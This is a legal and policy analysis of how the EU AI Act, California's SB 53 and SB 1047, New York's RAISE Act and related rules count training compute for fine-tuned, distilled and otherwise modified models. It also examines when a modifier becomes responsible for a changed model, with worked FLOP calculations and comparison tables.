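# How AI laws treat fine-tuned, modified and scaffolded models

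## Compute thresholds and the ways a trained model can be changed

Several AI laws use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide whether their strictest duties apply to it. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text or other data through the model and adjusts the weights step by step to improve the outputs. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation, or "training compute", above which a law presumes a model is powerful enough to regulate. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York.

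AI models rarely stay fixed after release, whereas a threshold of this kind suits a product that is finished once and sold unchanged. Developers keep training their models, other companies adapt them, and programmers build software around them that lets them do things they could not do alone. Statutes define their terms differently, so they differ in whether they take account of such changes and whom they hold responsible for the result.

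### Measuring training compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The thresholds count the total number of steps, so a slow chip that runs for a year can use up as much of the allowance as a fast one that runs for a month. For the language models that the laws mainly have in view, engineers estimate the total with a simple rule:

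training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments that software splits the training text into. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about four more.

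Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore roughly 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the European threshold and well under half of the Californian one. A model trained on the same data would need slightly more than a trillion parameters to reach 10^26 FLOP. The rule also fits a figure from the European Commission, which gives 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large data set. That figure implies about 17 trillion tokens, close to what Meta used.

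The rule gives only an estimate. If a model uses just some of its weights for each token, the calculation should include only those weights. The rule also covers one main training run and leaves out anything a developer does to the model afterwards.

### Why legislators chose compute

The case for compute thresholds begins with scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves predictably as developers increase compute, data and parameters. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, say these laws are the foundation of the thresholds. If compute tracks capability, and capability tracks the potential for harm, a regulator can use compute to decide which models to examine more closely. Both relationships are approximate, and Pistillo and Villalobos themselves describe the approach as "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

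Developers can also estimate roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, whereas they can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. California's SB 53 relies on this. Its definition of a frontier developer, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, includes someone who has only started training but "intends to use" enough compute. The law also directs a state department to review its definitions every year and consider whether people can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because outsiders can apply the formula only if they know the number of parameters and training tokens, and many developers no longer publish either.

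Another reason for a compute threshold is to spare small companies. Few firms can afford to train a model at 10^26 FLOP, and the opening findings of SB 53 include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The act also limits its heaviest duties to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, counting affiliates. But in the same findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

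California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a more basic doubt in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. His veto message contrasted counting the cost and computations behind a model with evaluating the system's actual risks. The EU Act partly addresses that doubt, because its threshold creates only a presumption that a model belongs in the stricter tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and the stricter tier is for the most capable of them. According to the European Commission, a provider whose model is above 10^25 FLOP may argue that it does not match the most advanced models, and the Commission may place a model below that threshold in the stricter tier if its capabilities or impact warrant it.

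### How a finished model changes

Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, classify 48 ways of adapting an existing model. They criticize the inconsistent vocabulary, in which "fine-tuning" can mean updating all the weights, some layers, or small added parts. For laws based on compute thresholds, it matters most whether a technique changes the weights and whether it uses training compute. It also matters who carries it out, because someone has to bear the legal duties.

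Fine-tuning here means further training that adjusts the weights of an already trained model (the base model), usually on a small and carefully chosen data set. The arithmetic is the same as in the main training run, or pre-training; only the amount, the data and the effects differ. Fine-tuning therefore uses training compute, though often not much. Pistillo and Villalobos compare three families of fine-tuned models with their base models, two tuned to follow instructions (Bloomz and Flan) and one tuned on mathematics (Minerva). In every case, the fine-tuning took less than a tenth of the original compute. Low-rank adaptation, a variant that needs even less compute, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

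Almost anyone can fine-tune a model. The original developer does it before release, and a downstream modifier, someone who is neither the developer nor acting for it, can do it afterwards with downloaded weights or through a paid service. Most researchers think that fine-tuning brings out or redirects abilities the base model already has and adds little general capability, although the gain on a narrow task can be large. This view helps explain why regulators have often overlooked fine-tuning.

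Reinforcement learning changes the weights by trial and error. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring method rates them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The scores may be based on which answers people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check that the answer is right. Much of the training compute goes into generating the attempts, so a formula for one pass over a fixed body of text captures it poorly. Original developers do most of the large-scale reinforcement learning, because it takes many chips and a large supply of tasks with reliable scores. Anyone who has the weights can do it on a smaller scale. Writers often treat reinforcement learning as a kind of fine-tuning, but SB 53 names the two separately.

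In distillation, a developer trains one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"). This changes only the student's weights and takes far less compute than reaching the same ability from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for a saving of up to about tenfold when developers reuse models in this way. By the formula, training a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is far below 10^25 even if the teacher was far above it. Developers use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, and outsiders can try it on any model whose outputs they can collect. A related method, model expansion, grows a larger model from the weights of a smaller one, also with some saving in compute. It is mainly a developer's technique, since it needs the weights and a sizable new training run.

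Scaffolding is software around a model, such as tools, memory and control loops, that lets the model do more without changing its weights. In a programming assistant, for example, the model proposes a change to some code, the surrounding software runs the tests and returns the error messages, and the loop repeats until the tests pass. Prompts and retrieval, where software looks up documents and gives them to the model, work similarly. Afdideh and colleagues group prompts and retrieval together because both change what the model reads. None of these methods uses training compute. Those who build scaffolding are often application companies or individual users who have never seen the weights, though model developers also build it for their own products.

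The last way to get more from a model is to run it for longer. Inference compute is the computation spent on running a model, about two operations per parameter for each token. A user can let the model reason at length before it answers, or have it make a hundred attempts and keep the best. Neither method changes the weights or the training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10^15 FLOP, so it would take nearly five billion such answers to equal the training run. A user can therefore multiply the compute spent on a hard problem many times and still use a tiny fraction of the training compute. Developers set the default amount of inference compute, and customers usually pay for it. Within limits, inference compute can replace training compute, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out, so a developer could train a smaller model and use more compute to run it.

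In practice these techniques overlap. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, so some of the apparent gain from inference compute depends on earlier training. Changing a model's weights does not always require much compute. Knowledge editing rewrites particular facts inside a model, and activation steering shifts its internal signals while it runs. Afdideh and colleagues say both can alter behavior substantially with negligible compute.

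### The laws and their status

| Law | Date | Compute threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26 operations | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Published July 2024 | 10^25 FLOP (presumption of systemic risk) | Rules for general-purpose models apply since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Passed 2024 | 10^26 operations and training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
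| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | 10^26 operations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted 2026 | 10^26 operations | Takes effect January 1, 2027; safety-framework and audit duties from 2028 |

At the end of 2024, by the count that Pistillo and Villalobos used, around 20 models exceeded the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and no known model exceeded the American threshold of 10^26. Executive Order 14110 required developers above the American threshold to report to the federal government, but that threshold covered no known model before President Trump revoked the order.

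EU legislators amended the AI Act in May 2026, and the best-known change delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The chapter on general-purpose models already applied. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, enforcement started on August 2, 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

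SB 53 keeps the 10^26 figure of SB 1047 but drops the cost test. It also drops much of the substance, including the duty to build in a full shutdown capability and the yearly outside audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It mostly requires disclosure, through safety frameworks, transparency reports and reports of serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the amended definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) matches California's almost word for word. New York has opened registration for large developers, and in November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois adopted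 the same figure and brought back the annual independent audit, the first such requirement in a US law according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

Federal preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, could still displace all three state laws, but nothing has displaced them so far. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and put some federal broadband money at risk. A White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement followed in 2026. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted at the end of November.

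*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws. In the House, the pending FRONTIER Act would bar new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what the state laws require. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants a federal minimum instead, which would leave more protective state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill is being redrafted to do this for a House that Democrats will control from January.

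The laws leave three questions open for anyone who changes a model. Does training after the main run count toward the compute threshold? When does a modified model become a new model, with a new party responsible for it? How should a law based on training compute treat capability gains that require no training?

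## Whether later training counts toward the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. The first run is below the American threshold of 10^26, but the two runs total 1.1 × 10^26, so the developer's duties depend on which operations the law counts. The EU and California count both runs. Executive Order 14110 did not settle whether fine-tuning counts, and one proposal would count it only when it is large compared with the original training.

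### Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2(b) of the order applied its reporting duty to any model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 operations. "Trained" could include fine-tuning, which is a form of training, or refer only to the run that originally produced the model. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the text doesn't settle the point, and they describe how a developer could have used the ambiguity. The developer would train a model using fewer than 10^26 operations, then continue training it on general-purpose data in a second run that is also below 10^26. If each run counted separately, the developer would owe no report, despite ending up with roughly the model that a single larger run would have produced.

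The 10^26 figure was a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce set more detailed technical conditions, which the order gave the Secretary 90 days to do. Those conditions could have settled whether later training counts, but the Secretary had still not set them at the end of 2024, weeks before the order was revoked.

The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", in section 3(k), did cover modification. It included any model that showed high performance at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. But this clause concerns what a model might do after modification, and it adds no operations to the count. While the stopgap threshold applied, a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP could apparently have met the definition without being subject to the reporting duty.

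### Cumulative compute in the European Union

Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, the presumption of systemic risk depends on the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111, one of the Act's explanatory passages, says that the total covers activities meant to improve the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model) and fine-tuning.

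An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes all compute used to update the weights directly or to generate synthetic data that is not public, even data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. A provider that merges several models, or starts from existing weights, must add the compute that went into those weights. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

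Providers may leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. They may also leave out evaluations, failed experiments, and research that helps only by teaching the staff something. Two other exclusions matter more for modified models: the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation, which doesn't count toward the student model, and the compute used to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning.

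The compute used to run the teacher seems to be treated differently. If Llama 3.1 405B generated a trillion tokens of private training data for a student, this would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which should count under the rule on synthetic data. The 8-billion-parameter student in the earlier example needs only about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for its own training, so generating the private data could more than double its total.

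*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed a narrower rule. The rule would count computation that directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The study's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the weight updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Reinforcement learning in language models raises the same issue, because the model trains on its own attempts.

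Erben and colleagues would exclude synthetic data that other developers could reuse, arguing that a company that makes its own data should not face a higher count than one that buys it. The Joint Research Centre says its collection of studies informed the guidelines, but the Commission included such data. It had little choice, since recital 111 lists synthetic data.

It is less clear whether training after release counts. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and anything the provider does to it later, before or after release, is part of the same model. Providers who expect to stay below 10^25 must keep tracking the model's total compute throughout its lifecycle, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. A model that its provider updates every few months could therefore cross the threshold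 years after its first release. A provider could object that recital 111 mentions only activities "prior to deployment". The Commission has a separate test for changes made by others, based on a third of the original compute.

The compute count is also approximate, because the Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10^25. Most fine-tuning uses too little compute to be noticeable within that margin. Erben and colleagues estimate that the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, in which the model trains on example answers, used about 1% as much compute as its pre-training.

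### California and New York

SB 53 is more explicit than either of the earlier texts. Its count "shall include" the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. Unlike the Commission's text, it lists no exclusions, and it does not mention synthetic data.

The law is less clear on whether the original developer's compute counts toward the threshold for an outsider who fine-tunes the model. Suppose a firm downloads a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10^23 FLOP. The result is a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained or started training a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The firm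 itself has used only 10^23 FLOP, so it may not meet this definition.

Taken literally, this definition leaves the firm out. California's attorney general could argue that the definition refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, and that those specifications include the original run. But then anyone who fine-tuned a large enough open model, even a student with one rented chip, would be a frontier developer, and the words "the person has used" would have little effect. That would also fit badly with the legislature's aim of sparing smaller companies. The literal reading is stronger, but the text does not rule out the other.

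The literal reading also leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25, the model passes 10^26 although neither company has used that much. Under California's SB 53, it would then be a frontier model, but neither company would be a frontier developer. Two subsidiaries of one group might try to divide the work this way, since SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but has no such rule for compute.

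The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's wording on both points, so it has the same uncertainty. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's client note, points out that post-training could push a model over the threshold even if pre-training did not. It advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the act covers them.

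According to JD Supra, the original RAISE Act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training with 10^26 FLOP costs around $100 million. At that rate, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause would have covered student models trained with about a twentieth of the main threshold's compute. The amendments removed the clause. A student model's own training compute still counts toward the threshold, but nothing in the new definition adds the teacher model's compute.

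New York may find it easier to clear up such points, because its act gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators replaced that power with the yearly review of the definitions. The review produces only recommendations, the first due by January 1, 2027, so any change to the definitions will need a new statute.

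### One model under each rule

The table shows how the rules apply to the opening case, in which one developer does both the main training run (9 × 10^25 FLOP) and the fine-tuning (2 × 10^25 FLOP).

| Rule | Compute that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | 1.1 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk, already on the main run alone |
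| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 9 × 10^25, because fine-tuning appears to count only if the base model was already covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Frontier model |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 1.1 × 10^26 | Frontier model once the act takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer also counts compute that a person "intends to use", so if the developer planned both runs from the start, it became a frontier developer when the main run began.

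The European threshold is so much lower that the main run alone exceeds it, so the fine-tuning makes no difference here. It would matter for a model trained with a tenth of the compute, with a main run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning of 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the European threshold, so the provider would have to notify the Commission.

Erben and colleagues also suggest a rule that could reverse the result. To reduce paperwork, they would let developers leave out operations that together make up less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asks about them. In the opening case, the fine-tuning is 18% of the total. If a regulator adopted this rule and the threshold of 10^26 that they also recommend, the developer could apparently leave out the fine-tuning and report a model below the threshold. Erben and colleagues defend the 20% figure as roughly the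 error in the estimates themselves, and they note that thresholds work on a scale of tenfold differences. That is reasonable for most models, but much less so for one near the threshold.

### Counting only fine-tuning above 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos considered adding the EU's word "cumulative" to the American rule but decided against it because they worried it would cover the routine fine-tuning that makes models follow instructions or behave acceptably. That fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. The broader rule would also be hard to enforce, since at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They proposed that fine-tuning should count only when, in one run or several, it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the original model.

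They derive the figure from a scaling law in the 2022 paper on Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. The law relates compute to test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pistillo and Villalobos take loss to fall in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. They estimate the random variation in loss at about 1%, so a drop of about 2% is needed for 95% confidence that the model has really improved. The required increase in compute follows:

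(new compute ÷ old compute)^(−0.15) = 0.98

new compute ÷ old compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

An increase of 14.4% is therefore the smallest that produces a detectable improvement, and they round it up to 15%.

The arithmetic is right, but the scaling law describes models trained from scratch, where developers enlarge the model and the data set together. Fine-tuning keeps the number of parameters fixed and usually uses narrower data, so the same extra compute may not bring the same improvement.

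The 14.4% estimate also wrongly applies the exponent of about 0.15 to the total loss. In the formula published with Chinchilla, loss has a fixed part of about 1.69, which no amount of training removes, and a part that shrinks as compute grows. The exponent applies only to the shrinking part. Chinchilla's total loss was 1.94, so that part was about 0.25. By that formula, cutting the total by 2% takes about three times the compute, not 14.4% more.

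That would suggest a much higher cut-off, yet far smaller amounts of training can improve particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that took about 2%. New abilities can therefore appear well below the 15% line, which is better defended as a convenient cut-off that leaves routine fine-tuning alone and catches very heavy retraining. It would, for instance, have counted the post-training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Erben and colleagues put that at about 20% of the model's compute budget, or a quarter of the pre-training compute.

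In the opening case, the fine-tuning is 22% of the original compute, so it would count and the model would be covered. Near the threshold, though, the rule can exempt a model that used more total compute than one it covers. A base model of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP fine-tuned with another 14% is not covered, although its total is about 1.13 × 10^26. If the base model is 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP and the fine-tuning adds 15.1%, the total is just over 10^26 and the model is covered.

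Pistillo and Villalobos mistakenly write that, with a 15% rule, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall within the American threshold of 10^26. Fifteen percent more compute would bring such a model to only about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A base model would need at least about 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP for 15% of fine-tuning to bring it to the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos may have taken 15% of the threshold itself, which is 1.5 × 10^25, and treated it as the size of the base model.

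The slip also affects the paper's argument that regulators could enforce the rule, which relies on a count of fewer than ten developers worldwide with models above 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Even fewer would have had a base model near 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so the conclusion still held at the time. SB 53 addresses the same concern about small modifiers differently. It counts all fine-tuning, however little, but on the literal reading it does not cover outsiders, because they have not used enough compute themselves.

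### The dispute over the EU's 10^25 figure

The effect of any counting rule depends on where the threshold is set, which is disputed in Europe. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it from 10^25 to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator with limited staff would do better to examine the 10 to 20 most advanced. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10^25 by various dates up to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide to give much idea of the regulator's workload, though it suggests the workload could be heavy.

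Improvements in training methods are also a reason to lower the threshold. Developers need less and less compute to reach a given ability, so a fixed threshold lets through increasingly capable models. Whether to lower or raise it depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model above some level of ability should fall over time. One meant to pick out the leading models should rise with the compute that leading developers use, which grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Erben and colleagues favor the second aim and want the threshold reviewed twice a year.

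The act's wording gives them some support. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and the Commission says in its guidelines that this level is not fixed. But a model does not become harmless because a better one has appeared. If the threshold is too low, the provider of a harmless model must notify the Commission and argue its case, and its duties continue until the Commission accepts the argument. If the threshold is too high, the Commission has to find and designate the dangerous models below it.

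Some critics want to supplement the compute test rather than change its threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now but calls for an optional test based on capabilities. It acknowledges that existing benchmarks are too unsettled to provide legal certainty on their own.

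The Commission has been slow to revise the compute threshold. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of it among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, although the Commission would depend on them more if it raised the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to a change, according to the same report. It has had the power to impose fines since August, and the threshold is still 10^25.

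## When a modified model becomes a new model, and who is responsible

Suppose one company trains a large model and publishes the weights, and another company retrains the model and sells the result. Lawmakers have to decide whether the second company has made a new model, with duties of its own, or whether the first company is still responsible for it. California's SB 1047 would have made the second company responsible only if the retraining was very heavy, and left the first company with duties for lighter changes. The European Commission also requires heavy retraining before the second company becomes responsible, but it measures this against the size of the original training run.

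### SB 1047's line at 3 × 10^25 operations

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a model above its compute and cost thresholds as a "covered model". Under the final text, a company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if that compute cost more than $10 million at market prices. The company then became the new model's "developer", with the full set of duties, including a written safety protocol, testing before release and a yearly outside audit. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year.

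Lighter changes produced a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer kept some duties. The bill listed four kinds:

- an unmodified copy
- a copy changed after training in ways unrelated to fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations
- a copy "combined with other software"

The last kind is very broad. A shop that built an untouched model into its customer-service program would have made a derivative.

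The bill defined "post-training modification" even more broadly, as changing a model's capabilities "by any means". Its examples were fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, removing safeguards, and integrating the model into other software. Before starting to train a covered model, the developer had to describe in its safety protocol how it would test for the risks of such modifications.

### Cheap fine-tuning under the literal wording

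The definition of a fine-tuned derivative also had a cost condition, which the list above leaves out. The fine-tuning had to use no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes almost all fine-tuning. A copy fine-tuned for $50,000 is too cheap to be a fine-tuned derivative or a new covered model. It is also neither an unmodified copy nor a copy whose changes are "unrelated to fine-tuning".

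At the price Pistillo and Villalobos estimate, $10 million buys about 10^25 operations, so the clause would have covered only fine-tuning that used between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations. If prices fell by two thirds, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $10 million, and no fine-tuned copy could meet both conditions.

The bill's history suggests a drafting mistake. The version introduced in February 2024 treated any modified copy as a derivative, however heavily someone had retrained it. Legislators later added a compute limit, and in August 2024 they added the $10 million figure to protect startups that fine-tune open models. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, explained that anyone spending less would have no obligations. The figure has that effect in the definition of a covered model, but the same words in the definition of a derivative also release the original developer from responsibility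 for changes that cost less than $10 million. Legislators apparently meant the original developer to keep that responsibility.

A court might have fixed this, since the bill required courts to construe it liberally. It could have relied on the "combined with other software" clause, because almost every working model runs inside another program, but that reading would have made the cost condition pointless. The original developer would have had some responsibility in any case. Its duty to test for post-training modifications applied however little they cost, and the original model could still have "materially enabled" harm caused by a cheaply modified copy.

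### The dispute over other people's changes

Open-source developers objected that the bill made them responsible for the actions of people they could not control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't see who modifies them or take them back. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in August 2024 that developers cannot predict every use of their models, and that the bill would hold them liable alongside whoever misused one. Critics feared that large companies would stop publishing weights in response, which would hurt the many universities and startups that depend on them.

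Wiener and the bill's sponsors replied that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee of safety, and applied only to developers who could spend more than $100 million on training. They also pointed out that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. The California Legislature limited the duty to report safety incidents to those same copies. It also restricted "critical harm" to disasters such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage, and excluded harm from information that ordinary people could find elsewhere.

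This reply only partly answers the objection, because other duties did not depend on control. Before release, a developer had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm, and it could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause such harm. A developer publishing weights therefore had to predict what strangers might do with them. The bill also voided license terms that shifted the developer's liability to those strangers. For a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could reach 10% of the model's training compute cost, and 30% for later violations.

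The strength of the objection depends largely on which changes a careful developer should expect. It is strongest when a modifier adds dangerous knowledge that the original model never had. It is weaker when a modifier removes safeguards, because the original model already had the dangerous ability and the developer can test what it does without them. If such a test shows that the model could help cause a disaster, the developer has a good reason not to publish the weights. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court decided how much care was reasonable under it, and SB 53 has no category for derivative models.

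### The EU's one-third rule

Under the EU's AI Act, modifying a general-purpose model can create a new one. The Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider, but the Commission's guidelines do. A modifier who counts as a provider can now be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises model providers, sent them its first formal requests for information on August 24.

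Under the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a base model in the stricter tier for systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other base model. The Commission starts to treat models as general-purpose at 10^23 FLOP.

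A modifier that passes the threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it used. But if the base model was in the stricter tier, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all of that tier's duties, including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

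The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. Under the formula for training compute, a third of the original compute trains the same model on a third as many tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 5.2 trillion tokens, or 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Very few modifiers train on anything near this scale, and the Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Even the post-training of DeepSeek-R1, which took about a quarter of the pre-training compute, would have fallen below the threshold if an outside company had done it.

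The rule also applies only to outsiders, since the original provider's later versions count as the same model, even under a new name. The European Commission says it can't yet draw a good boundary between small and large updates and chose this approach for legal certainty. A version released today may therefore fall under the August 2027 deadline for older models if it descends from one of them.

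It can be unclear who the modifier is when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's paid service. The Commission decides this case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

### Working through the EU rule

The table applies the rule to several cases. All figures are in FLOP.

| Base model | Modification | Bar | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
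| 3 × 10^25, figure known | 5 × 10^24 | 10^25 | No |
| 3 × 10^25, figure unknown | 5 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
| 9 × 10^24, figure known | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| 9 × 10^24, figure unknown | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |
| 3 × 10^25, four modifiers in turn | 9 × 10^24 each | At least 10^25 each | No, none of them |
| Any large model | Very small, weakens safeguards | A third of the original | Not on the compute criterion |

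The first two cases involve the same model and the same modification, but the modifier's duties depend on whether it can estimate the original compute. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask for that figure, which they could do when they negotiate a license. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an article by the law firm Orrick, recommends that providers and licensees address responsibility for modifications in their contracts.

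The relative threshold also rises with the base model's training compute. If the base model was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier could use up to about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP without becoming a provider in Europe. That exceeds California's threshold, so the same company would be a frontier developer under SB 53.

The rules leave a gap in the case of the 9 × 10^24 base model. If the original provider did this extra training, it would have to notify the Commission, because the total compute passes 10^25. If an outsider does it, the outsider isn't a provider under the compute criterion, because the training uses only 22% of the original compute, and the original provider's own model is still below the threshold.

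The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed a rule that would have covered this case. A modifier would have taken on the systemic-risk duties if the combined compute passed 10^25 and the modifier knew, or should have known, the original compute. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise no one would have assessed the modified model's systemic risks, since the original provider had no duty to do so. That reasoning still holds, but the final guidelines omit the rule. The Commission could argue that the modifier had significantly changed the model's capabilities, because the one-third threshold is only an indication.

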